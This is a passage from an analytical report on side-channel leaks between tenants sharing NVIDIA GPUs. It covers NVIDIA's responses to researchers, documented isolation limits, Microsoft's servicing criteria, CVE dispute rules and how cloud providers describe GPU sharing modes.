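The researchers largely agree with the first description. They write that their work mainly demonstrates coarse-grained identification of programs, and they describe a more detailed attack as a future possibility. Because one counter covers 2 megabytes, pages that belong to two tenants can share a counter. An attacker could bring the count close to the limit, let the victim run, and then count how many more reads it takes to make a page move. The researchers say this could reveal the number of the victim's reads to within 5%. NVIDIA's reason therefore fits most of what they demonstrated, but it may not fit later attacks.

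They reject the second reason in a footnote, replying that their attack does not require the attacker and victim to share a physical NVLink connection. They add that on systems with several GH200s, tenants without a shared link can still disturb each other through the driver and memory management. Their measurements support this, because most of the delay that the attacker measures arises in the driver before any data crosses the link.

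NVIDIA's second reason is also ambiguous. NVIDIA uses "NVLink" both for links between GPUs and, with the suffix C2C, for the link between the CPU and GPU inside a GH200. If it meant the links between GPUs, its answer doesn't address the attack, which works within a single GH200. If it meant the internal link, two MIG instances on one GH200 necessarily share it. NVIDIA would then in effect be saying that customers who don't trust each other should not share a GH200, although it recommends MIG to cloud providers with many tenants.

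NVIDIA's promises apply differently to the two leaks. The counters belong to the GPU's memory management unit, so the claim about the entire memory system covers them, but the list of separate parts omits them, as it does the TLB. The driver runs on the CPU, and MIG divides only the GPU. NVIDIA never said that each instance would have its own driver, though a tenant told that others cannot affect its work might not think to ask whether the driver is shared.

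vGPU could help, because it gives each tenant a separate driver. NVIDIA does not offer it on machines with Arm processors, such as the GH200, so a MIG instance in a container is the strongest separation that tenants of one GH200 can get. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also suspect that vGPU might just move the delays to the manager program in the hypervisor. They cite another attack, MIGraine (Di Santi, Di Dio and Giuffrida, 2026), which uses page faults to spy across MIG instances even when each belongs to a separate vGPU. That makes their suspicion more plausible, although page faults are a different mechanism.

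NVIDIA responded differently to the two most recent studies, although the attacks in both could identify one of 20 language models with about 94% accuracy. It asked Gu and colleagues for an embargo and pointed them to better isolation in its newer chips, but told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that they had not found a security issue. NVIDIA may have responded differently because the L2 cache is on its list and the page counters are not. It may also have done so because the H100 attack reveals finer detail, the exact length of an answer, which would have been hard to describe as "coarse-grained".

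| Study | Leaking part | Did NVIDIA promise to separate it? | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Last-level TLB (A30, A100) | Not on the list, but covered by the claim about the entire memory system | NVIDIA opened a ticket and later said that Hopper mitigates the leak |
| *Veiled Pathways* | PCIe link (A100) | No, though the slowdowns conflict with the claim that clients cannot affect each other's work | NVIDIA acknowledged receipt |
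| Gu and colleagues | L2 cache, through memory barriers (H100, H200) | Yes | NVIDIA gave no plan for Hopper and said that Blackwell isolates better; AMD planned a brief restating best practices |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Page-migration counters (GH200) | Not on the list, but covered by the claim about the entire memory system | NVIDIA did not consider it a security issue |
| Nazaraliyev and colleagues | Driver common to all containers (GH200) | No, though the delays conflict with the claim that clients cannot affect each other's work | Same reply as for the counters |

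## Is a documented limit a good reason to decline a fix?

A documented limit can be a good reason to decline a fix if customers have a safer option. NVIDIA would struggle to use this defense for the leaks researchers have reported, because its guides to the sharing modes don't mention side channels. According to the researchers, NVIDIA has mostly given other reasons.

### The reasons NVIDIA has given

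Six groups of researchers reported leaks to NVIDIA between 2022 and 2026 and described its response. The table sorts those responses by the reason NVIDIA gave. Those with two reasons appear twice.

| Reason | Leak | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The product never promised this separation | None openly, though "not a bug" (TLB under vGPU) could mean this | NVIDIA's own manuals |
| Removing the leak would cost too much speed | Turn lengths under time-slicing | Measured slowdowns |
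| Too little information leaks | Page counters and driver on the GH200 | A more precise attack |
| Customers who distrust each other don't share this part | Page counters and driver on the GH200 | How providers rent out the hardware |
| Newer hardware isolates better | TLB under vGPU, memory barriers on the H100 | The same attack on a newer GPU |
| No reason reported | TLB under MIG, PCIe link under MIG | |

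None of the six accounts shows NVIDIA openly citing its documentation as a reason to decline a fix. Only the vGPU reply might be based on the documentation, and that reply has other plausible readings.

Most of the reasons NVIDIA gave are factual claims that outsiders can check. If someone builds a more precise attack on the GH200, for example, "coarse-grained" will no longer be a good reason to decline a fix. But the remark about newer hardware only shows where NVIDIA has put its effort, not why owners of the old hardware should go without a fix.

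An appeal to the documentation would be a stronger reason to decline a fix than any of these. It would apply to a leak of any size, however easy the fix, because the vendor could say that it never offered the separation. That makes the argument worth examining carefully, even though NVIDIA has barely used it.

### The argument from the documents

A vendor could put the argument like this:

1. The vendor told customers that this mode does not keep tenants apart in this respect.
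2. Customers could have known this when they chose the mode.
3. A safer mode was available to them.
4. Therefore the leak is expected behavior, and the vendor owes nobody a fix.

"Owes" here refers to what customers can fairly expect. It can't mean a legal duty, because NVIDIA says in its security policy that customers' rights are set by its agreement with each customer and that nothing on the policy page adds to them.

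Before 2026, a documented limit was a fairly good reason to decline a fix for MPS. Suppose an operator in 2024 had put two unrelated customers on one A100 through MPS, and one had spied on the other. The operator would have had little ground for complaint, because NVIDIA's manual recommended MPS only for cooperating processes and the operator could have used MIG instead. Zhang and colleagues had also written in 2023 that a cloud must not use MPS to share a GPU between users who distrust each other, and had criticized earlier attack papers for unrealistically assuming that clouds do.

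Neither NVIDIA nor Zhang and colleagues gave side channels as the reason to avoid MPS, but an operator can follow the advice without knowing the reason.

### When nobody wrote the limit down

The argument that a documented limit justifies declining a fix applies less well to the other leaks, because NVIDIA has never said that it doesn't provide side-channel isolation. It does say this outright about some other kinds of isolation.

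A vendor might reply that customers should assume a product lacks any protection the vendor doesn't promise. That rule is reasonable among experts. No chip maker can list everything its product fails to do, and researchers have been publishing timing attacks on shared processor caches since at least 2005. But customers can follow the rule only if they know about it, and NVIDIA doesn't state it in its guides to the sharing modes.

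The rule would also discourage vendors from warning customers about limits. A warning that tenants may be able to spy on each other could reduce sales, and a vendor has no reason to publish one if saying nothing protects it just as well. The argument benefits customers only if a vendor has to state a limit before using it to decline a fix.

NVIDIA's list of the parts that MIG separates omits the last-level TLB and the PCIe link, but its broader claims about MIG's isolation make no exception for them. Someone defending NVIDIA would cite the list, while a customer would cite the broader claims. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A manual isn't a contract, but the same approach seems fair here, since NVIDIA chose the wording and was the only one who knew which parts the instances shared.

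### Who could have known

Even a clear warning may not reach the people at risk. The operator chooses the sharing mode and has reason to read the manual. A tenant may not know which mode the operator uses, or even that it shares a GPU. The operator can accept a risk for itself, but it can't fairly do so on behalf of tenants who don't know about the risk.

This doesn't automatically mean that NVIDIA owes the tenant a fix. If NVIDIA warned the operator clearly, most of the responsibility shifts to the operator, who should either choose another mode or warn the tenant. But a documented limit can't shift responsibility for something the operator had no way to find out.

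Several of the reported leaks involved hardware sharing that the manuals didn't disclose. Zhang and colleagues had to edit page tables in GPU memory to discover that MIG instances share a TLB. Nazaraliyev and colleagues cite a patent and a patent application for the design of the GH200's page counters, but they had to run their own experiments to show that the counters serve all instances.

Because the research has been published, someone who buys an A100 today can find out that its instances share a TLB. The claim that customers could have known is therefore stronger for new buyers than for people who bought one in 2020, though it still depends on operators reading conference papers.

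### Whether the safer mode is available, and safer

NVIDIA recommends MIG to anyone worried about turn lengths. Kim and colleagues note that MIG exists only on server-grade GPUs from the Ampere generation onward, so the owner of a consumer card would have to buy a different product rather than switch to a safer mode. Virtual desktop customers couldn't use MIG either when Jin and colleagues wrote their paper, because it didn't yet support graphics. On a GH200, tenants may already be using the strongest mode available, a MIG instance in a container, when the leak occurs.

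For customers who have MIG, the advice protects against the leak they asked about, since programs in different instances don't take turns. But it may expose them to another. Under time-slicing, an attacker could recognize which neural network a neighbor was training. Gu and colleagues could recognize, about as accurately, which language model a neighbor was running under MIG on an H100. The two experiments used different victims and different GPUs, so they don't show that the modes leak equally. MIG also closes some leaks that time-slicing leaves open. Still, a tenant who moved to MIG on an H100 to hide which model it runs might not succeed.

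Giving each tenant a whole GPU is nearly always possible, and it stops all the leaks that depend on sharing a chip. It may not stop the driver leak on a machine with several GH200s, where containers with separate GPUs can still share a driver. It also means an operator needs seven A100s to serve seven tenants who now share one. If "don't share" counts as a safer mode, a vendor can always meet the requirement to offer one. It seems fairer to ask whether the vendor offers a safer way of doing what it sold the product to do. NVIDIA sells MIG as a way for cloud customers to share a GPU securely, so "don't share" is not a satisfactory answer for MIG.

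### Changing the boundary after the sale

NVIDIA can change its documentation at any time, and has done so. It also reserves the right, in its security policy, to change its process without notice and to decide case by case. A GPU may stay in use for years, so the manual its owner relied on when buying it may no longer exist when someone reports a leak.

A vendor does no harm by expanding its promises after the sale, provided the product can meet them. Narrowing them is more troublesome, because a vendor could then turn any reported flaw into expected behavior by adding a sentence to the manual. There is no sign that NVIDIA has done this. The MIG guide kept its broad claims after researchers reported leaks, and NVIDIA removed advice from the MPS guide that it could have cited in its own defense.

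A vendor that learns it can't keep a promise should withdraw it quickly, so that new customers aren't misled. But the withdrawal shouldn't count against people who bought the product earlier. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalog of vulnerabilities, similarly doesn't apply new rules to records it has already published.

### The case for the vendor

NVIDIA has good reasons for its position. An engineer who spends a month hiding which neural network a tenant is training can't spend that month fixing a driver flaw that lets a tenant take over the machine. There are also many side channels to fix. The six reports involve at least five different shared parts, and almost anything else that tenants share could produce another side channel. If NVIDIA accepted every one as a bug, it would have to divide, clear or disguise most of the chip.

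Fixes can also slow down people who don't need them. Many GPUs have a single user, or several who trust each other, and these users would lose computing time if NVIDIA made every turn equally long to hide how much work each program has. NVIDIA could make such a fix optional, and Kim and colleagues discuss turning on defenses only when a detector flags an attack. But NVIDIA would have to test each option on every supported GPU, and some operators who need it would never turn it on.

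A less obvious argument is that fixing a few leaks could leave customers worse off. Suppose NVIDIA blocked the turn-length attack and announced the fix. Some operators would conclude that strangers can now safely take turns on a GPU, although the caches and the TLB would still keep traces of each program's work. A plain statement that time-slicing isn't meant for people who distrust each other would protect those operators better than a series of partial patches. Everyone could plan around it, and researchers would know in advance which findings NVIDIA will treat as bugs.

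This last argument is a good one, but it supports NVIDIA only if NVIDIA actually makes the statement. The arguments about engineering effort and speed don't depend on documentation. They would apply equally to a leak across a boundary that NVIDIA had promised, and they are weak for any leak that it could close with little work or slowdown. In *Veiled Pathways*, an attacker learned about a neighbor from a monitoring function that NVIDIA could probably restrict in a driver update. A documented limit would be a poor reason to leave that function open to every tenant.

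### How Microsoft draws the line

Microsoft has published a much more explicit version of the argument for Windows. It released a draft of its criteria for fixing security flaws in June 2018 and the first full edition that September. Microsoft (2018) said it wanted to tell researchers and customers how it decides when to issue a security update and what kinds of flaws it intends to fix.

In the current edition, Microsoft asks whether a reported flaw violates the goal or intent of a security boundary or security feature, and whether it is severe enough. If both are true, Microsoft intends to fix the flaw in supported versions of Windows "where commercially reasonable". Otherwise, by default, it will only consider a change in the next version.

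Microsoft then lists ten boundaries, such as those between users, processes and virtual machines. It also lists three "non-boundaries" that people often mistake for boundaries, and 16 defense-in-depth features. These features make attacks harder, but Microsoft doesn't promise to fix ways of getting around them. The GPU examples in the table are only rough counterparts, since the criteria don't cover NVIDIA's products.

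| Category | Microsoft's default response | Example in Windows | Rough GPU counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Fix it if it is severe enough | One VM can't access another's data | The divided L2 cache under MIG |
| Non-boundary | Consider it for the next version | Windows Server Containers | MPS under the old advice |
| Defense in depth | Possibly improve it in a later version | Address space layout randomization | A less precise CUDA timer, if NVIDIA introduced one |

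The entry on Windows Server Containers is an example of a well-documented limit. Microsoft states that these containers share a kernel (the core of the operating system) and are not intended for "hostile multitenancy", meaning tenants who may attack each other. It tells customers with such tenants to use Hyper-V isolated containers, which fall within the virtual machine boundary that Microsoft intends to defend. Those customers therefore get an alternative whose flaws Microsoft has committed to fix. NVIDIA's advice to use MIG comes with no such commitment. When Gu and colleagues reported a leak in MIG on the H100, NVIDIA gave them no details of any plan to mitigate it on that generation.

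Microsoft also says that a component is not a boundary unless Microsoft names it as one. NVIDIA would need the same rule to rely on the gaps in its manuals, but Microsoft's customers can read the rule in advance.

According to Threatpost, the test in the 2018 draft of the criteria was whether a flaw violated "a promise made by a security boundary". The current wording, "goal or intent", is arguably broader, which would matter for MIG. NVIDIA could argue that the memory barrier leak breaks no specific promise about the L2 cache, but it would be harder to argue that the leak is consistent with the goal of dividing a GPU "securely".

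Microsoft has also changed its boundaries after release. In January 2019, four months after the first full edition, it added Windows Server Containers and the administrator-to-kernel step to its list of non-boundaries. It added a new boundary in October 2024. Microsoft records each change and its date in a revision history, so customers can check what it said when they made a purchase. NVIDIA removed its advice on MPS from its guide, and customers have to compare stored copies to find out roughly when.

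Copying Microsoft's format wouldn't settle every dispute about GPUs. Microsoft mostly defines its boundaries by whether someone can "access or tamper with" code and data, and an attacker who infers a neighbor's model from timing arguably does neither. NVIDIA would still have to decide whether isolation includes protection against such inferences, and tell its customers. The severity question would also let NVIDIA decline to fix minor leaks across a real boundary. NVIDIA's answer that the GH200 leaks are coarse-grained belongs under that question, because it concerns how much harm a leak does, not whether the leak crosses a boundary.

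### An excluded flaw that Microsoft fixed anyway

Microsoft sometimes patches flaws that don't cross what it considers a security boundary. It doesn't treat the step from administrator to kernel as a boundary, because administrators already control a Windows machine. But attackers with administrator rights still want to get into the kernel, where they can disable security software and hide themselves. The security company Avast found that Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, was doing this through a flaw in a Windows driver. Avast told Microsoft in August 2023, and Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2024-21338, in February 2024.

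Under its criteria, Microsoft could have left the flaw for the next version of Windows, but real attacks were an obvious reason to fix it sooner, and the fix was small. The researchers report no real attacks using the GPU leaks, most of which would be much harder to remove. The case therefore doesn't show that NVIDIA should have fixed them, but it does show that a vendor can treat a clear documented limit as a default and reconsider when the facts change. NVIDIA did something similar in February 2019, when it released drivers to restrict access to performance counters, even though its current manuals promise no side-channel isolation between programs that take turns.

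### Who decides what counts as a vulnerability

A vendor decides what it will fix, but it doesn't have the final say on what enters the CVE catalog. The CVE Program authorizes organizations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) to assign CVE numbers. Many CNAs are vendors that, like NVIDIA, assign numbers for their own products.

The current version of the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which took effect on August 25, defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, including conditions that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" considerably weakens the argument from the documents. If customers reasonably expect one VM not to observe another, a leak between them can be a vulnerability even without a promise of isolation in any manual.

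Under the rules, other CNAs should agree if a vendor says its product has a vulnerability, but there is no corresponding rule for when the vendor says it doesn't.

Under the CVE rules, a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) may decide that a default setting is not a vulnerability if it is consistently well documented and widely known, but should decide the opposite if the setting causes surprising or poorly documented security behavior. These rules are about settings, so they apply to hardware side channels only by analogy. The analogy favors NVIDIA on the multi-user MPS server, which an administrator has to turn on and which comes with a warning about lost isolation, but not on time-slicing, which is the default on its GPUs and whose guide doesn't mention side channels.

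The CVE Program gives a vendor's claims much more weight for physical attacks, such as opening a machine to read its memory. A weakness to these attacks counts as a vulnerability only if the product has a feature, supported claim or policy that defends against them. The program does not apply this rule to all attacks, although doing so would closely match the idea of a declared boundary.

### How to challenge a refusal

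If a flaw is public, the vendor gets the first chance to assign a number. If the vendor refuses, or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a Root, an organization above it in the program, must decide for itself whether there is a vulnerability. If the Root finds one, it must have another CNA assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal.

Anyone could now try this with the vGPU leak, since Jin and colleagues have published their paper and code. NVIDIA could repeat that the leak is not a bug, but the Root would have to judge for itself.

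If the flaw isn't public and the vendor says there is no vulnerability, anyone who wants a CVE number has to use the dispute process. An earlier version of that process (CVE Program, 2022) required disputes to start with the responsible CNA and then move up through the Roots above it. VulDB's *CNA Rules* lists a revised version in force since July 2025. Researchers who have agreed to an NVIDIA embargo can't use the 72-hour route until NVIDIA releases them to publish.

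The CVE Program also requires a CNA to offer a way to request a CVE number without terms that restrict the work needed to assign it and publish a record. Otherwise the CNA loses its right to the first decision. NVIDIA's program on Intigriti forbids researchers to disclose anything without written permission, which might conflict with this rule if it were the only route. But NVIDIA also accepts reports by email, and that may be enough.

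If a CNA can't reach a clear decision on a challenge after a good-faith effort, it should assign a CVE number so that people can at least identify and discuss the issue. The catalog can also mark a record as "disputed" and include an explanation. A disputed record for the vGPU leak would let an administrator see both the researchers' finding and NVIDIA's objection.

It's uncertain how a Root would rule on these leaks. The memory barrier leak on the H100 has a good chance of getting a CVE number, since it reveals the exact length of a model's answers across a cache that NVIDIA says it divides. The turn-length leak's chances are less certain because many experts regard such leaks as a normal consequence of sharing a processor. In their accounts of reporting the leaks, the researchers don't mention requesting a CVE number or disputing a refusal, so apparently nobody has asked a Root to rule.

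### NVIDIA's missing definition

NVIDIA doesn't define "vulnerability" in its published security policy. In the reporting instructions for one of its public code repositories, NVIDIA asks for reports of anything that "meets NVIDIA's definition of a security vulnerability", but doesn't give the definition.

The closest thing NVIDIA has to a working definition of a vulnerability is in its Intigriti rules, which require researchers to explain how a flaw can harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. All the reported leaks literally meet that test, since each reveals something about another tenant. NVIDIA also lists dozens of kinds of report it won't accept, from missing cookie flags to email bombing, but the list doesn't include side channels.

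A researcher who finds a new side channel therefore can't predict whether NVIDIA will consider it a bug. It is also hard to tell afterwards whether NVIDIA applied the same standard to two similar reports. NVIDIA may have followed a consistent internal rule when it responded differently to the H100 and GH200 leaks, but outsiders can't check.

### Declining to fix and declining to publish

A vendor can refuse to fix a leak and still tell customers about it. Engineering effort and lost speed, the main reasons for refusing a fix, hardly apply to publishing a notice. After Gu and colleagues sent AMD their findings, for example, the company planned a security brief for its customers but announced no change to its GPUs. NVIDIA has also published guidance on Rowhammer, asking owners to change settings and review how they share GPUs.

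NVIDIA's usual policy ties the decision to disclose a leak to the decision to fix it. It gives CVE numbers to resolved issues and normally publishes a bulletin once a remedy exists or is planned. The CVE Program recommends that numbering authorities assign numbers to vulnerabilities whether or not a fix exists, though NVIDIA isn't required to follow this recommendation. But if NVIDIA can't fix a leak, only customers can deal with it, and they need to know about it to do so.

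The CVE Program also recommends publishing a vulnerability when people other than the vendor need to act on it or assess the risk. Leaks between tenants fit that description because NVIDIA can't know whether the people sharing a particular GPU trust each other, but the operator often can. Gu and colleagues warn that the danger is greater when users believe MIG prevents all leaks between tenants and so take no precautions.

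NVIDIA's policy arguably calls for a notice in at least one of these cases. The company says it usually intends to notify customers of a vulnerability once it has identified a practical workaround. It told Kim and colleagues that privacy-sensitive users should adopt MIG and confidential computing, which sounds like a workaround. But the policy applies only if NVIDIA considers the leak a vulnerability, and without a published definition of the term, it's unclear whether it does.

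There are reasonable objections to giving every such leak a CVE number. Scanning tools would flag every A100 for as long as it stayed in service, and administrators with no fix to install might learn to ignore the warnings. A notice could also alert attackers to a leak, although this matters less once researchers have published their code.

A few sentences in the manuals would avoid most of these problems. NVIDIA could list the parts that tenants share in each mode, state that it doesn't prevent one tenant from inferring information about another through them, and say which mode to use when tenants don't trust each other. Operators would then see the warning when they choose a mode, not after a scan. NVIDIA could also cite this documented limit when it declines a fix, at least to customers who bought their GPUs after the warning was published.

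## What do cloud and platform providers tell their customers about these modes?

Many people who share an NVIDIA GPU follow a cloud or software provider's setup instructions and may never open NVIDIA's manuals. The guides from eight such providers deal at length with one program using up memory that another needs. They cover faults much less, and none mentions side channels. Only Google tells customers not to run mutually untrusted workloads on the same time-sliced GPU.

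### How Amazon and Google describe the same mechanism

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer managed Kubernetes through Amazon EKS, Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) and Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS). Their customers usually rent whole GPUs and divide them among their own users. The providers therefore write their guides for these customers, as operators, and the users who share a GPU may never see the guides.

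Amazon and Google both rely on NVIDIA's time-slicing, which Google calls time-sharing, but they seem to contradict each other about the isolation it provides. According to AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS*, time-slicing "does not offer memory or compute isolation" between Pods, the groups of containers that Kubernetes runs as a unit. According to Google Cloud's *Share GPUs across workloads with GPU time-sharing*, it isolates the address spaces, performance and errors of containers that share a GPU.

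AWS and Google Cloud are both right about memory. AWS denies that memory capacity is isolated, explaining that one Pod can allocate memory that other Pods need. Google Cloud claims that address spaces are separate, and adds in the next sentence that GKE doesn't enforce memory limits. If one Pod takes 20 gigabytes of a 24-gigabyte GPU, a second Pod has only 4 left. But, as Google claims, the first Pod still can't read what the second stores there.

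The statements about performance are harder to reconcile. AWS warns that a Pod may slow down when another is busy and that the GPU doesn't guarantee any Pod a proportional share. Google Cloud claims performance isolation in *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE*, apparently because the GPU can interrupt a running program to give every process a fair turn. This stops one program from holding the GPU indefinitely, but a job that needs the GPU for ten minutes will still take about twenty if another program is equally busy. Google also tells customers to expect "certain performance and latency compromises", so AWS's description is the better one.

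AWS's list of considerations doesn't mention fault isolation, while Google Cloud claims to provide it. Google's claim matches what NVIDIA promises for GPU contexts, but not NVIDIA's statement that replicas lack fault isolation. A customer whose job has to survive a neighbor's crash could therefore read that faults are isolated, that they aren't, or nothing on the subject, depending on whose guide they use.

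Both clouds share GPUs through the same NVIDIA mechanism, but a reader who compares them might conclude that Google's version is more secure. Each program on a time-sliced GPU has its own page table, so programs don't share a memory space. Some nevertheless take "no memory isolation" to mean that tenants can read each other's data. vCluster, which makes software for dividing up Kubernetes clusters, writes in a blog post that all Pods on a time-sliced GPU "see the same memory space" and that this could expose data between tenants.

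The mistake makes operators more cautious, but it might also lead them to install software that caps each container's memory and assume the exposure is gone. The cap only stops tenants from using up each other's memory and does nothing about side channels.

### Who is supposed to share

AWS suggests time-slicing for development environments where several users share a GPU. This is consistent with its warning if the users are colleagues who can tolerate an occasional out-of-memory error. AWS doesn't state that condition, so the suggestion as worded also covers a company that rents out programming notebooks to the public.

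One of AWS's two newer ways to set up time-slicing lets Pods share a GPU only if they refer to the same request for it and are in the same namespace, a division of a cluster that operators often give to one team. AWS doesn't present this restriction as a security measure. The other way lets Kubernetes automatically place Pods from different namespaces on one GPU. It divides the GPU into shares, but AWS notes that these affect only how many Pods the scheduler puts there, not how much memory each Pod can use. Both options are still at an early test stage.

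AWS's recommended settings also keep the ordinary resource name for shared GPUs, so a Pod that requests a GPU may get only part of one without the Pod's owner noticing. AWS suggests using a separate name if an operator has both shared and dedicated GPUs.

Google Cloud is the only provider of the eight that addresses trust directly. It tells customers to use time-sharing only for workloads "in the same trust boundary", to avoid security issues. This warning is stronger than NVIDIA's, whose time-slicing guide contains no such instruction. But Google doesn't explain what the security issues are, and it puts the instruction under "Limitations" at the end of a setup guide. The overview that helps customers choose a sharing mode repeats all three isolation claims and suggests time-sharing for "multiple users" who test or prototype workloads. It omits the warning, so a manager who picks a mode from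 the overview and leaves the setup to someone else would miss it.

In its guide to AKS, Microsoft recommends MIG for production and time-slicing for development, testing and uneven workloads. It warns that time-slicing lacks hardware-level isolation, but the consequences it describes are contention and unpredictable speed. Whether a job is in production doesn't reliably show whether the people sharing the GPU trust each other. One team may own all of a company's production jobs, while hundreds of students who don't know each other may share a university's experimental GPU.

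Red Hat recommends time-slicing in OpenShift AI wherever "full GPU isolation is unnecessary", and leaves customers to judge when that is. It says MIG isolates memory and faults, and describes time-slicing as sharing memory "without strict isolation". It leaves readers to infer that a fault in one time-sliced workload may affect others.

Kubernetes developers have their own driver for sharing NVIDIA GPUs, and AWS uses it for its newer options. Kubernetes SIGs' *GPU sharing* is meant to explain when to choose time-slicing, MPS or MIG, but it was still a "Coming soon" placeholder in May 2026.

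### Google kept advice that NVIDIA dropped

In 2026 NVIDIA removed from its manual the advice to use MPS only for cooperating processes, but Google Cloud still gives a weaker version of it. Google calls MPS "optimal for cooperative processes acting as a single application", which is weaker because "optimal" sounds like advice about speed. It also tells customers that their workloads must tolerate MPS's limits on memory protection and error containment. Google recommends MPS for batches of small jobs too, and these need not belong to one application. Microsoft lists "tightly coupled parallel workloads" as one of several uses for MPS and warns that MPS offers minimal isolation.

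Google's memory limits for MPS protect against accidents better than against a hostile tenant, because a tenant who writes a workload's configuration can override them. By default, GKE puts two settings into each container that cap its share of memory and SMs. Google Cloud's *Share GPUs with multiple workloads using NVIDIA MPS* gives an example in which three containers can share an L4 GPU and one of them has 7,607 megabytes free. Overriding the settings raises that figure to 7,952. The increase is small, but Google doesn't specify whether there is a ceiling.

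MPS on GKE also requires a setting that lets containers communicate with programs on the host machine, and Google Cloud warns three times that this creates security risks. Its sample configuration for memory limits also runs the container in privileged mode, which gives it extended rights on the host. That may be fine for a demonstration, but an operator who copied it for untrusted tenants would create a much more serious vulnerability than any side channel.

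### Companies that sell part of a GPU

Companies that sell fractions of a GPU have more reason to discuss trust, because their customers may be strangers to each other.

In an older, undated introduction to its cloud GPUs, Vultr says that plans with less than 10 gigabytes of GPU memory use "temporal partitioning", in which virtual machines take turns. The smallest plan is a twentieth of a GPU, so as many as 20 customers might be taking turns on one chip. An instance on one of these plans has to wait when its neighbors are busy, but in the same introduction Vultr answers the question "Are vGPUs shared?" with "No" and says that a customer's instance "never waits for other processes". Vultr's answer is accurate for memory, which each vGPU has to itself, and fairly accurate for the larger plans, which use MIG.

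Vultr's answer omits NVIDIA's caveat that time-sliced vGPU is for customers who don't need strict isolation of computing power. Vultr comes closest to a warning when it recommends whole servers for the most demanding "performance and security requirements", but it doesn't explain why they are more secure. A newer Vultr guide correctly describes vGPU as sharing one physical GPU among several virtual machines. But Vultr's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) About Cloud GPU* (2024), last updated on May 26, 2026, no longer addresses the subject.

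Alibaba Cloud and Tencent Cloud have each written software that divides a GPU among containers. Alibaba Cloud's *What is cGPU?* claims that containers "cannot interfere with each other's workloads" and suggests the product for rendering "in multi-tenant environments". In an older blog post, Alibaba Cloud recommended vGPU for multiple tenants and container sharing for a single tenant, but the current description doesn't make this distinction.

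Alibaba Cloud's *GPU sharing overview* uses "memory isolation" to mean a limit on how much memory each Pod can use. In its example, one Pod requests 5 gibibytes and another requests 10. Without isolation, the first Pod can take 10, leaving too little for the second to start. With isolation, the first Pod fails when it tries to exceed its 5. The example does not cover one Pod reading another's data.

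Tencent Cloud's *qGPU Overview* similarly promises "strong isolation" of memory and computing power, so that sharing doesn't affect a customer's performance. It doesn't cover faults or tenants who don't trust each other.

hosted·ai makes software for providers that want to sell the same GPU several times over. It moves customers' data between GPU memory and ordinary system memory as needed, "without the consumer knowing this". hosted·ai promises a hard memory limit for each team and, unusually, also states that the data in a team's memory is isolated from other users. But tenants who don't know about this arrangement can't easily judge how many neighbors they have.

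### What enforces a memory limit

Kubernetes normally assigns whole GPUs. Several products add memory limits for containers that share one, and some of these limits are harder to evade than others.

| Product | What enforces the memory limit | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|
| MIG | The GPU itself | Only certain fixed sizes |
| MPS memory partitioning on Linux 6.14 or later | Usually the Linux kernel | Doesn't fully track memory that CUDA moves between CPU and GPU; doesn't work with MIG |
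| The same on older Linux versions | NVIDIA's driver | The same |
| Alibaba's cGPU | Alibaba's kernel driver | A driver flaw can crash the whole machine |
| HAMi-core | A library in the container that intercepts CUDA calls | May fail to load in some containers |
| NVIDIA's KAI Scheduler without HAMi-core | Nothing | Relies on programs to limit themselves |
| NVIDIA Run:ai | Software that NVIDIA doesn't describe in detail | Unknown |

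HAMi is an open-source project for dividing GPUs and other AI chips, and its HAMi-core library enforces limits. *GPU-Virt-Bench* (2025) describes the library as sitting between a program and CUDA. The library rejects any memory request that would bring the container's total use above its limit. It also intercepts calls to NVIDIA's monitoring library, so a program that checks the GPU's memory gets only the container's limit.

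The weakness of this design is that it runs inside the tenant's container, so whether the limits work depends on the container's contents. Cozystack's *GPU Sharing with HAMi*, written for version 1.5 of a platform that gives tenants their own Kubernetes clusters, reports that both memory and compute limits work with Ubuntu 20.04. The compute limit fails with Ubuntu 22.04, and both fail with Ubuntu 24.04, because HAMi-core relies on a function that newer versions of a basic Linux library no longer contain. The limits fail silently, so a tenant could escape them just by choosing a recent version of Ubuntu while the operator believed they were in force.

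HAMi may have fixed this by June 2026, when it posted an example that used an Ubuntu 24.04 container. In the same post, HAMi announced that NVIDIA's KAI Scheduler, an open-source program that grew out of Run:ai, would adopt HAMi-core in its next release. Until then, the scheduler only checked that requests added up to no more than the GPU's memory. A container that requested 2,000 mebibytes could still use all the memory on the GPU. OpenNebula's *Deployment of the NVIDIA KAI Scheduler* notes that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, takes 90% of a GPU's memory by default, so users had to lower that setting themselves.

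HAMi calls the result "hard isolation", but a Pod can opt out by adding one line to its configuration. An operator who lets tenants write their own configurations would have to block that line. The label also covers only memory, and limits on SMs are still on the project's roadmap.

A limit in the kernel or driver is harder to escape, because a tenant in an ordinary container can't replace either. NVIDIA contrasts its newer MPS memory partitioning with "older userspace memory limits" for this reason among others. According to Tencent Cloud's *Description* of qGPU, Tencent also uses a kernel driver to divide computing time, normally giving each task equal turns. But a flaw in the kernel can affect everyone on the machine. According to Alibaba Cloud's *cGPU FAQ*, versions 1.5.7 and earlier could lock up and crash the Linux kernel, which would stop every container on that machine, so the claim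 that containers cannot interfere with each other was wrong for those versions.

NVIDIA's *GPU Fractions*, part of the documentation for Run:ai, distinguishes between address spaces and memory capacity more clearly than the cloud guides do. Each Pod has its own virtual address space, and Run:ai also enforces the amount of memory the Pod requested. But Run:ai uses ordinary time-slicing by default, and *GPU Fractions* doesn't repeat NVIDIA's warning about faults. NVIDIA seems to have sharing between colleagues in mind, since its example is a department of 32 researchers who each get half of an H100.

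An optional Run:ai scheduler might reduce one side channel. NVIDIA's *GPU Time-Slicing* describes a "fair" mode, in which jobs can use time that their neighbors leave idle, and a "strict" mode, in which a job with half a GPU gets exactly 2.5 seconds of every 5. In fair mode, a tenant could tell that a neighbor has gone idle because the tenant's own job speeds up. Strict mode should hide that, and perhaps also the turn lengths that Kim and colleagues measured. NVIDIA offers strict mode for predictable speed and makes no claim about secrecy.

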